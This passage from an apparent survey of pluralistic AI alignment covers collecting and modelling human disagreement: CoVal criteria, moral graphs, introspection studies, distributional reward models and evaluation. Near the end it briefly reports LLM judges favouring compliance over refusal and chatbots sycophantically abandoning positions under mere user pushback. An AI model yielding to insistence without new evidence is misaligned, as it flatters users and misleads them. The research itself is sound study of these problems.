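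Real differences will be smaller than these. In Riketta's experiment, students who read two good and two bad adjectives differed from those who read four good ones by about 2.2 points when converted to the same scale. Groups of 20 people were enough to detect this difference. Groups of that size are practical for a few hundred contested questions, though not for a whole dataset, and each person needs to visit only once.

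Rating scales introduce their own errors. An annotator who gives high ratings to everything will look torn about everything, so the form should include some questions with an obvious answer, such as who is president of South Africa. An annotator who reports a strong case for both sides of those questions is using the scale differently from other people. Asking about kindness may also prompt annotators to think of a case for silence that had not occurred to them, so the overall choice should come first. But annotators may then play down the side they have just rejected. A developer can reverse the order for some annotators to measure the effect.

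With more than two criteria, the developer must also decide how to combine the ratings of those on the same side. Adding them up would give extra weight to overlapping criteria, such as "value human equality" and "respect human rights" in the list of 21. Using only the strongest rating on each side avoids this but ignores the combined force of several separate reasons.

The choice of criteria determines which conflicts the form can detect. Suppose an annotator is torn because he once promised his own father the truth and has regretted keeping that promise ever since. He might rate both honesty and kindness low because he thinks that, in the abstract, they have little to do with his conflict. The index would then class him with people who don't care which reply the user gets, unless the form also let him add his own criterion.

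## Asking people for their reasons

OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, and let them write in their own criteria, an option the man who made a promise to his father would need. The company first used the responses to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). That work concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues then released the participants' criteria as a dataset in *CoVal* (2026), so that others could study why people had disagreed.

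### What participants did

The prompts were invented questions on which people's values differ, such as whether everyone should stop eating beef. Language models wrote four answers to each from different points of view, so that participants who disagreed about values had something to choose between. For each prompt, a participant worked through five steps:

1. Flag any answer that is unacceptable, and explain why.
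2. Rank the four answers by personal preference, and explain the ranking.
3. Rank them again by what would be best for the world, and explain that too.
4. Judge how important the question is, how likely they would be to ask it, and whether it has a single correct answer.
5. Rate six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, then write and rate criteria of their own if they wish.

A positive rating means that an answer should meet the criterion, and a negative one means that it should not. The size of the rating shows how much the participant cares. Participants spent a median of about 22 minutes on each prompt, compared with three to five seconds for each choice between video clips in the 2017 experiments.

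Hitzig and colleagues then used language models to remove criteria that were irrelevant, unclear or contradictory, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Their example of a contradictory criterion is "be neutral and take a position on one side". The person who wrote it may have been careless, but someone who is torn might write the same thing, so this cleaning can delete some of the conflict a developer is looking for.

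### One ranking for yourself, another for the world

In the published data, 14 people ranked the answers about beef. Answer A summarised the environmental, medical, ethical and cultural considerations, while answer B stressed each person's freedom to choose. For themselves, seven people preferred A, six preferred B and one ranked them equally. For the world, eight preferred A, three preferred B and three ranked them equally. One participant ranked an answer defending beef as part of cultural heritage first for themselves and last for the world.

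So some of the apparent split in the personal rankings comes from differences in taste that people don't want to impose on everybody. On the diagnosis question, someone might want candour in their own family but think that a chatbot used in many countries shouldn't press it on others. The world ranking is the better guide to a default answer, though the personal one is more useful for adapting to a user. But eight of the 14 gave the same ranking both times, perhaps because they saw no difference or wanted to finish sooner.

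The flags help to identify firm objections. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) reused the flags and rankings from 319 prompts. For 175 prompts, at least one answer had no flags, and such an answer is an obvious candidate for a default. For the other 144, every answer had at least one flag.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether a united minority had grounds to block an answer. Under their rule, a larger group can block more answers, but only ones that all its members reject. To block one of four answers, more than a quarter of participants must flag it and rank it last, leaving aside an adjustment for people whose flags and rankings conflict. On 50 of the 319 prompts, such a minority could block an answer that at least half the participants accepted. This pattern looks more like a split population than careless clicking, although a typical prompt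 had only about 17 participants, so the minority could be as small as five people.

Some participants also ranked an answer they had flagged higher than one they had not. This could be a slip, or they may have liked the answer but thought a chatbot shouldn't give it, which would be a conflict between criteria.

### What the ratings could separate

The ratings carry participants' numbers, so a developer can see how each person rated several criteria. Hitzig and colleagues didn't use them to sort prompts into the four explanations of a 60–40 vote, but the data permit it. Suppose 100 people rated two criteria for the diagnosis question, "Encourage openness with the parent" and "Put the parent's peace of mind first". The candid reply meets the first and the silent reply meets the second. These invented ratings show what to look for:

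| What lies behind the 60% | Openness | Peace of mind | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus: all 100 people | 2 | −2 | 2 and −2 |
| Split population: the 60 | 10 | −10 | 2 and −2 for all 100 |
| Split population: the 40 | −10 | 10 | |
| Forced guess: the 20 | 10 | −10 | 2 and −2 for all 100 |
| Forced guess: the 80 | 0 | 0 | |
| Conflict between criteria: all 100 people | 9 | 5 | 9 and 5 |

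If different people rate the same criterion in opposite ways, that suggests a split between them. If one person gives high ratings to criteria that favour different answers, that suggests internal conflict, and ratings near zero suggest indifference.

Each of these signs can mislead. Two high ratings indicate a conflict only if no answer could meet both criteria, and an honest, gently worded reply may well satisfy someone who rated both honesty and kindness 10. Someone with strong views about the question can still give a criterion zero because it seems irrelevant. Participants can also give a positive rating when they mean a negative one, or the reverse. One criterion, for a question about polygyny in Senegal, reads "Do not mention Senegal, or mention another country". Its average rating is negative, as expected if people wanted the answer to stick to Senegal, but anyone confused by the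 double negative would appear to hold the opposite view.

Criteria that participants wrote themselves are also limited because each was rated only by the person who wrote it. Suppose the man who made the promise writes "Warn that people can regret telling the truth" and rates it 10. The other participants never see it, so we can't tell whether they would agree, object or not care. Prompts have an average of 15.4 criteria, so if everyone saw the same six ready-made ones, about nine have only one rating. Treating the missing ratings as zeros would make a new idea look like one that nobody else cared about.

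A developer could fix this by having other people rate the written criteria in a second round. Collective Constitutional AI, the source of the 21 principles in the previous section, similarly had participants vote on each other's statements.

### Turning criteria into a score

Hitzig and colleagues released two versions of the criteria. CoVal-full keeps all the criteria that survived the cleaning, including those that contradict each other. CoVal-core keeps up to four per prompt. To produce it, language models and human reviewers reworded every criterion so that its weight was positive, merged duplicates, and selected the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with one another.

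Each version gives an answer a score. The core score is the share of the criteria that the answer meets. For the full score, each criterion that the answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4),

and the total is divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but not much more. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that its author alone rates at 10.

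To check whether these scores predict what people prefer, the researchers ran a second study with 982 participants and 140 of the prompts. Participants ranked three answers: the earlier favourite, a version that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. They preferred the higher-scored answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the participants' average ranking better, with agreement of 0.75 for CoVal-full and 0.76 for CoVal-core, compared with 0.5 by chance.

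Disagreement among participants can explain much of the gap between these results. If 65 of 100 people prefer one answer, a score that puts it first matches the crowd's ranking but only 65% of individual choices.

The test was also fairly favourable to the method, since one of the three answers had been rewritten to satisfy the criteria. On the four original answers, agreement with the crowd was 0.61 for CoVal-full and 0.58 for CoVal-core, although the researchers caution against comparing the two studies directly. Rewriting an answer to meet extra criteria may also make it longer, and some people may have preferred the rewritten answer for that reason.

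CoVal-core could lose something important and still nearly tie with the other version, because the benchmark was an average ordering and a score could do well on it while ignoring a minority completely. For the polygyny question, some participants wanted the answer to stick to economics without moral or religious commentary, and others wanted it to include the relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core contains neither request. The remaining criteria include a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality, but a reader couldn't tell from them that people disagreed about how much else to cover.

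On the diagnosis question, the loss would be worse in a split population. "Put the parent's peace of mind first" has an average rating of −2, so rewording it to have a positive weight would turn it into something like "Do not put the parent's peace of mind first". If that criterion made the final four, the list would include an instruction for the chatbot to avoid what 40 people want most.

CoVal-full keeps the 40 people's ratings, but its score uses only their averages. In the table, mild consensus, a split population and forced guesses all produce averages of 2 and −2, so their scores are identical. For people in conflict, the averages are 9 and 5, so candour still leads by 4 points before the scores are divided by the highest achievable score. Training on any of these scores would recreate the problem with the original 60%, even though each participant had given 22 minutes of their time.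 Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that any single score for a contested prompt encodes a particular compromise, and recommend reporting results under different weightings or for different groups.

People can inspect a score built from written criteria and object to its parts, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model's score. In one prompt, a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. A version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering met all four core criteria, while the chat version met two. The chat version lost points because it neither supplied a short script nor encouraged the parent to express unconditional love. A critic who thinks a chatbot shouldn't prescribe such things can delete those criteria and recalculate the score.

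The criteria on the same list include a tone that avoids personal opinions and an answer affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional beliefs would probably say these two conflict, so even deciding which criteria are compatible depends on somebody's values.

### Asking what people pay attention to

Two people who both rate honesty at 10 may mean different things by it. One may care about not overstating the evidence, and the other about how a listener might misunderstand. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to identify such differences by interviewing people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice.

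The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions, such as what a chatbot should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about a real decision in their own life and what they had looked for when making it. It then summarised their answers on a "values card", which they could edit.

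Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They called the resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows a moral graph. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought their own value's position in the graph was fair.

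The interview works well for learning how one person handles a conflict between their own values. A nurse might explain that she notices whether a patient has been asking questions before she decides how much to tell them. This often reconciles honesty with kindness, and it suggests a useful question for the chatbot to ask the user. A rating of 9 for openness and 5 for peace of mind would show that she was torn, but not how she deals with it.

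The moral graph is less suitable for finding a split population because Klingefjord and colleagues designed it to find agreement. An arrow needs only a majority, so a 60–40 vote about which value is wiser produces the same arrow as a 95–5 vote unless the developer keeps the counts. The researchers also left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, which they estimated at about 4% of the total. A developer studying disagreement would most want to see those cases.

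GPT-4's stories may also have produced some of the agreement. The researchers had it present the change as a plausible gain in wisdom, and they accept that a convincing story might sway people. Showing some participants the same change in reverse would help measure this effect.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Both methods depend on people being able to say what matters to them. Psychologists have doubted this at least since 1977, when Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason.

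Later experiments tricked people into defending choices they had not made. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions that secretly reversed two of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with AI answers. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page labelled the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they were asked why it was better. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the name "morning star" passed from the planet Venus to Lucifer. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

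The reasons people gave are more informative than the 91% of swaps they missed:

| Reason given after a swap | Share of 200 |
|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 9% |
| Fitted the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped-in answer | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

About a fifth of the reasons were therefore clear inventions. But when people missed the swap and still gave a specific reason, it fitted their real choice 62% of the time. Many seem to have remembered why they chose an answer and barely looked at the swapped one. The many vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", may be a bigger practical problem, since developers can learn nothing from them.

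Wu's page also hid the other answer, which annotation platforms often keep in view, and language models sorted most of the reasons. In ordinary annotation, people could invent reasons more or less often than Wu found.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size and traffic noise, and then reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. For the average participant, the correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. Decision scientists who heard about the homes experiment had predicted only 0.44. When people chose between films, the correlation was 0.57.

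People might achieve this by watching their own choices, as an outsider could, without insight into their reasons. So Morris and colleagues showed other participants the same choices and paid them to work out the weights. These observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the original participants had received no bonus for accuracy. But accuracy varied widely between people, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained the difference.

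These findings are compatible. Wu asked people to explain one judgement about an unfamiliar text, while Morris and colleagues asked them to summarise 100 choices whose features were laid out in a table. People may know roughly what they care about and still be poor at explaining a particular choice. If so, their ratings of general criteria are more trustworthy than their written reasons for picking a particular answer. But people may describe their moral choices less accurately than their choices of homes. Morris and colleagues note that people may not want to know, or to reveal, what drives their choices about others, and participants in the 2012 survey failed to recognise their own moral opinions.

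Someone may also reasonably endorse a criterion that didn't affect their choice. An annotator who picked the candid reply because it was longer can sincerely believe that patients have a right to know. That belief is useful for writing a policy, but it doesn't explain the 60 votes.

CoVal's design allows a more direct test. Of the 982 people in the second study, 685 had also taken part in the first, and they ranked new answers to prompts whose criteria they had already rated. If their ratings reflect real reasons, each person's own ratings should predict their new ranking better than another participant's ratings do. Hitzig and colleagues report only how well the pooled scores predicted rankings. A developer running a new survey could also have half the participants rate the criteria before they see any answers, when they have not yet made a choice to justify.

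Simpler checks catch people who aren't thinking about the criteria at all. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), annotators rank the values that bear on a question, and a reviewer compares each person's rankings with the order in which the form lists the values. Annotators whose rankings match that order 30% to 60% of the time get a reminder. Another check rejects answers based mainly on a lower-priority value. In preference data, that rule would discard the answer of the nurse who ranks honesty first but recommends silence for this particular family.

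## Training and evaluating models on the richer labels

Even when a developer records every annotator's choice, ordinary reward models make little use of that information. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of split votes and also tested whether reward models treat contested pairs of answers differently from pairs that people agree on. They found very little difference.

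### Contested pairs look like any others

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with only the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's label. They tested each model on 500 new pairs. One HelpSteer2 model, trained on majority labels to predict helpfulness from 1 to 5, rated one answer 1.57 points higher than the other on pairs that annotators agreed about. The gap was still 1.34 points on pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions.

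In theory, training on every label should fix this, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes should learn a score difference of 0.405 for a 60–40 pair and 2.94 for a 95–5 pair. But the training data has only about four votes per pair, and the model has to predict preferences on new pairs from their text alone. On MultiPref, using every label lowered the model's average confidence in the response it preferred from 79% to 67%, even on pairs where annotators agreed. The model seems to have become less confident about all pairs without learning which ones people disagree on.

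Zhang and colleagues also used the score differences to detect contested pairs, treating a small difference as a sign of disagreement. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Nemotron, a published reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.40, so a larger model is not an obvious remedy.

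Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare chatbots, and the judge in this study had the same weakness. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones, but in only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators called a tie, so it could often detect equal quality but not disagreement. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often in contested pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%), but this gap disappeared where annotators had strong preferences on both sides (65.0%).

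The judge also favoured particular kinds of answer. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For unclear requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked what the user meant. A chatbot that rightly asks whether the dying parent would want to know could therefore score lower.

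### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. The simpler one works as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a mean score, r, and a standard deviation, s. Together they describe a bell curve of possible scores.
2. To predict a vote between A and B, imagine drawing one score from each answer's curve. The chance of a vote for A is the chance that A's draw is higher: P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.
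3. The penalty for each vote is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, as in ordinary training.

If an answer's results against many alternatives are all unusually close to 50–50, training can fit them by giving the answer a wide curve. The other version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score values, so its curve can have more than one peak.

The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model's input did not include which criterion they had used. The researchers calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between the answers' mean scores. For the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 after training on helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on harmlessness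 data alone and 0.53 on the mixture. For the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower share on the mixture shows that something missing from the input affected the choices. Here it was the annotators' instructions, but a population with opposing values could produce a similar drop.

The spread also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response to 25.1% of test jailbreaks. The version with fixed score values did worse (32.1%) when the researchers compared mean scores, but better (13.4%) when they compared the bottom 1% of each answer's range. Its accuracy on harmless requests was 66.2% with both comparisons, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

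This pessimism suits safety better than disputes about values, because it penalises any answer that some people dislike. In the earlier example of college advice, a pessimistic score would favour an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, because most users would rather not read about it.

Zhang and colleagues improved the bell-curve version by training it on ties and on the difference between slight and significant preferences. The model predicts a tie if the two draws are within 0.5 of each other and a significant preference if they are at least 1.5 apart. They also accounted for people's tendency to give similar answers similar scores. For HelpSteer2, they trained another model to predict the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5.

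| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curve, wins and losses only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, with ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share giving each rating | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

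The improved models detect disagreement better with little or no loss of accuracy, which is how often the model prefers the answer an annotator chose. Still, a detection score of 0.648 means the model ranks a contested pair above an agreed one about 65% of the time. That is good enough for deciding which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for treating any single pair as contested.

### What a variance leaves out

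A variance is another single number, and votes alone don't determine its size. The formula gives 60% for candour if the two means are 0.253 apart and the combined standard deviation is 1, and also if the means are 2.53 apart and the combined standard deviation is 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves every predicted vote unchanged.

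Their remedy is to label each answer against two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". A score of 0 marks the line for acceptable, and a score of 1 marks the line for excellent. If 90% of people call a reply acceptable and 30% call it excellent, then Φ(r/s) = 0.9 and Φ((r − 1)/s) = 0.3, which gives a mean r of 0.71 and a standard deviation s of 0.55. If 70% call another reply acceptable and 50% call it excellent, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 1.9. The second reply has the higher average but divides people far more.

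In the experiments, other AI models supplied these labels. After training on MultiPref, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 73.2% for a plain bell-curve model and 82.1% with labels from a published reward model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.3%. Some of the RewardBench gain may therefore be knowledge transferred from the labelling model. A developer interested in human disagreement would need several people to judge each answer against the two standards.

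Even a correctly scaled variance can't distinguish the four explanations of the 60–40 vote. If we code votes for candour as 1 and votes for silence as −1, the variance of a single vote is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 in all four populations. The split population is the only one in which all of that variance comes from differences between people.

Ratings contain more information than votes, because their distribution has a shape. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an opposition index to measure one aspect of it:

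index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

Suppose half the annotators rate a text 1 and half rate it 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The variance and the index are both 1. If instead three quarters rate it 2 and the rest divide equally between 0 and 4, the variance is still 1, but the index is only 0.06.

Predicting disagreement from a text is harder than measuring it. On three collections of offensive or hateful posts, predicted and observed variance correlated at about 0.3 to 0.45. The models also tended to underestimate the index on the posts that divided people most. The researchers used a small text encoder, and many posts had only four or five ratings, so the observed variances were unreliable.

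*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes a more flexible approach. Its model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a set of scores, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 draws from a distribution that can take any shape. On HelpSteer2, the predicted helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high human ratings, but also for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, which is a high rate of false alarms.

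Two clusters of ratings still don't show whether nurses disagree with each other or each nurse's own ratings vary. The clusters could come from two groups with firm, opposing views, or from nurses who each rate the candid reply 5 on some days and 1 on others. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to ask each nurse the same question more than once or collect separate ratings for each criterion.

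Wang and colleagues trained a model on separate criteria. Their 569,000 examples have ratings on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and training skips any attribute for which an example has no rating. The model gives each answer 19 scores, but the researchers average them before choosing between answers. A developer looking for conflict between criteria would need to examine the scores before they are averaged.

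### Does keeping disagreement improve a chatbot?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went beyond reward models and measured the effect on finished chatbots. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The study covered 1,761 answers, each rated by 3.1 people on average.

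The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models with direct preference optimization. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs. The table gives the average change in score from before this training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
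| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The reduction in toxicity was about 53% larger when every rating was kept (0.242) than with majority voting (0.158). In a separate comparison, it was about 22% larger with five-point ratings (0.242) than with two-point ones (0.198).

The amount of training data may explain part of both results. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 to learn from, whereas a majority vote leaves at most one per answer. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set contained only about 260 answers. The two-point version also dropped everyone who had chosen "neutral".

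Like majority voting, averaging leaves one rating per answer, yet it worked about as well as keeping all the ratings. This suggests that much of the benefit came from preserving intermediate judgements rather than from keeping each rater's judgements separate. Majority voting also suits this data poorly, because three raters with five options will often give three different ratings.

Lower toxicity is a good result, but it doesn't show that a chatbot handles conflicting values better. A chatbot can reduce toxicity by being bland or refusing to answer, and nobody asked the outvoted raters whether they found the new answers acceptable. Men rated the original answers 18% less toxic than women did, so people disagreed about toxicity itself. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but using it as the only judge imposes a single view of toxicity, even though the training data had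 preserved several.

The study also shows a drawback of training on several criteria at once. Of the answers people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic. Models trained on both criteria reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for models trained on toxicity alone. Both kinds of model became more emotionally aware, and the difference between their gains (0.084 against 0.068) was not statistically significant. When researchers merge labels for conflicting criteria into one training set, the training method determines how the criteria are traded off.

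### What linked choices add

A developer can use the disagreement between people more directly by recording which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show how to use these links when the aim is to give the answer with the highest average score across users.

Ordinary training assumes that all annotators have the same score difference. Suppose half the annotators score candour 2 points higher than silence, and the other half score it 0.8 lower. The average difference is 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two halves choose candour 88% and 31% of the time, so candour gets about 60% of the vote. Ordinary training estimates a difference of only 0.39 from that vote, because disagreement pulls the vote towards 50%.

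Shirali and colleagues add a correction:

share of votes for A ≈ σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × V

Here σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, σ″ is its second derivative, d is the average score difference and V is the variance of people's score differences. When d is positive, σ″ is negative, so more disagreement means a closer vote.

To estimate V, the developer trains an extra model on pairs of choices made by the same person, so that it predicts how likely someone is to make both. The developer then gives it the diagnosis question twice, and it estimates the chance that one person would choose candour both times. Subtracting the square of the overall vote share from this chance leaves the variance in people's probabilities of choosing candour, which is τ/4. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives V. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but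 the model has to generalise from how people's answers to different questions are related.

In the example, the corrected formula gives a difference of 0.61, close to the true 0.6. But the correction can also increase the error. In an earlier example, 90 people slightly favoured candour and ten found it appalling, so the true average was −0.38. Ordinary training on that vote gives an estimate of 0.405, and the correction moves it further from the true value, to about 0.49. The formula is an approximation around the average, so it becomes inaccurate when a small group is very far from that average.

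With more labels, a developer can do better than an approximation. Suppose someone from each of three user types judges every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each type's odds of choosing A are e raised to that type's score difference. The chance that all three choose A, divided by the chance that all three choose B, is therefore

e^(d₁ + d₂ + d₃),

which depends only on the sum of the differences. Training on the unanimous pairs alone will therefore find the right average, given enough data.

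The drawback is that this method discards every pair on which the types disagree, even if the developer paid for the labels in order to learn from disagreement. If five types each independently chose candour 60% of the time, they would be unanimous on only 8.8% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training penalty of this direct kind must ignore the contested pairs if it is guaranteed to find the right answer.

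The researchers tested the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B with three invented types of user: one preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. The trained chatbot's preferences matched the average score on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary training on anonymous votes. To get enough unanimous pairs, the researchers redrew the simulated votes until all three types agreed, which would be impossible with real annotators.

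A developer can avoid wasting labels by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and relabeling the data with the averages. This requires knowing the types, collecting enough data on each and paying to train several models.

### A reward function for each annotator

Sharing most of the learning between annotators can reduce that cost. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses linked labels to learn a few reward functions that all annotators share and a set of weights for each annotator. An annotator's score for an answer is the weighted average of the shared functions' scores.

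Suppose one shared function rewards openness and scores the candid reply 4 and the silent one 0. Another function rewards gentleness and gives the opposite scores. Someone who puts all the weight on openness has a score difference of 4 and chooses the candid reply 98% of the time. A torn nurse with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 has a difference of 0.4 and chooses the candid reply 60% of the time. To represent someone who doesn't care, the model would need a third function that scores both replies equally.

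In principle, such a model could represent a split population, inner conflict and indifference separately. But it learns the functions from choices, so they may not correspond to anything as recognisable as openness or gentleness. The nurse and the indifferent person also make similar choices on this question, so the model could learn which weights to give them only from their choices on other questions.

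Written reasons might help to tell such people apart. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains language models on individual annotators' labels and explanations, then tests whether another model can match each output to the right one of four annotators. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On one dataset, even strong systems did only moderately better than chance, partly because the four annotators often cited the same evidence. On another, people's habits of scoring and explaining made them easier to recognise, though a model could reproduce those habits without learning what the person values.

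Developers can also ask an AI model to simulate the labels they can't afford, but simulations are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes collecting real human labels where they should help most. In tests on role-play data, the researchers prioritized one chosen group and poorly represented individuals, and used real labels for 20% of comparisons. Models trained only on real labels predicted preferences better than models trained only on simulated ones, and this method recovered 75% to 86% of that difference.

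### Evaluation without a single right answer

Accuracy is a poor measure of success on contested questions. On the diagnosis question, a model that always predicts candour matches the choice of 60% of annotators, and no model can do better without knowing which annotator is choosing. A developer who selects models by accuracy alone therefore has no reason to prefer one that represents the other 40%.

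A better test compares the predicted share of votes with the actual share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a set of reward functions, each with its own ranking of the answers. The set is calibrated if the share of functions that rank one answer above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer the candid answer and three of five functions rank it higher, the squared error is 0. A single function that ranks it higher predicts a share of 1, so its error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. On held-out prompts from four datasets, sets of only two to four trained functions often had lower errors than the best possible single function.

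That comparison favours the sets because it counts only which answer the single function ranks higher. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that predicts a 60% chance of candour would also have an error of 0. Calibration also can't show why the vote split. If everyone mildly preferred candour, two of the five functions would still rank silence higher. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to match the vote shares.

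The number of annotators also affects the measured error. With four votes on a question that splits people 60–40, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06, because the observed share varies by chance. Developers should compare a model's error with that figure rather than 0.

To check whether a model has learned the cause of disagreement, a developer needs test questions with richer labels than votes. If annotators answer the same questions more than once, the developer can check whether the model predicts the right amount of stable disagreement. If they can also choose "neither", the developer can check whether it predicts the undecided share. If the labels identify the annotator, the developer can also test predictions for each person and report the results separately for people who are often outvoted.

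Rankings of whole chatbots need a different check. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a ranking changes when some annotators are removed at random. With majority voting, one person's absence can reverse a close result. The paper's alternative gives partial credit when the correct grade is uncertain but, like Dawid and Skene's method, assumes that every answer has a correct grade, so it doesn't suit the diagnosis question. The stability test doesn't need that assumption. A developer could remove the people who favour silence and see whether a different chatbot comes first. If so, the overall ranking depends on who was in the sample, and the developer should also report each group's ranking.

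Language models can do some of this judging, but their agreement with people needs checking, especially on contested questions. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply. On a yes-or-no scale, the model's agreement with the most common human label was 0.80 when three or four people had chosen that label and 0.755 when only two had.

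Zhang and colleagues found a more serious problem in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests in which a model judges the responses. They used a distributional reward model to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, one chatbot asked the user for clarification, and it lost five times. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This makes comparisons of general ability fairer, but developers should keep the removed prompts as a separate test of how their chatbots handle divisive requests.

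In that separate test, the standard for a good answer should depend on why people disagree. If the population is split, people from both camps can judge whether the reply describes their position fairly. If individuals are torn, they can judge whether the reply explains the trade-off. If a fact is missing, they can judge whether the reply asks for it. The developer should also sample several replies to each prompt. Chua and colleagues point out that training designed for diversity can still end up with a single target answer when several would be acceptable.

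A single reply doesn't show whether the chatbot will stand by it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) recommends adding a second turn in which the user pushes back, and rewarding a change of position only when the user gives new evidence or a new argument. Suppose the chatbot has explained the case for candour and for silence. It should keep the case for candour in its answer if the user merely insists that silence is right, but change its advice if the user adds that the parent has asked the doctors not to share bad news.
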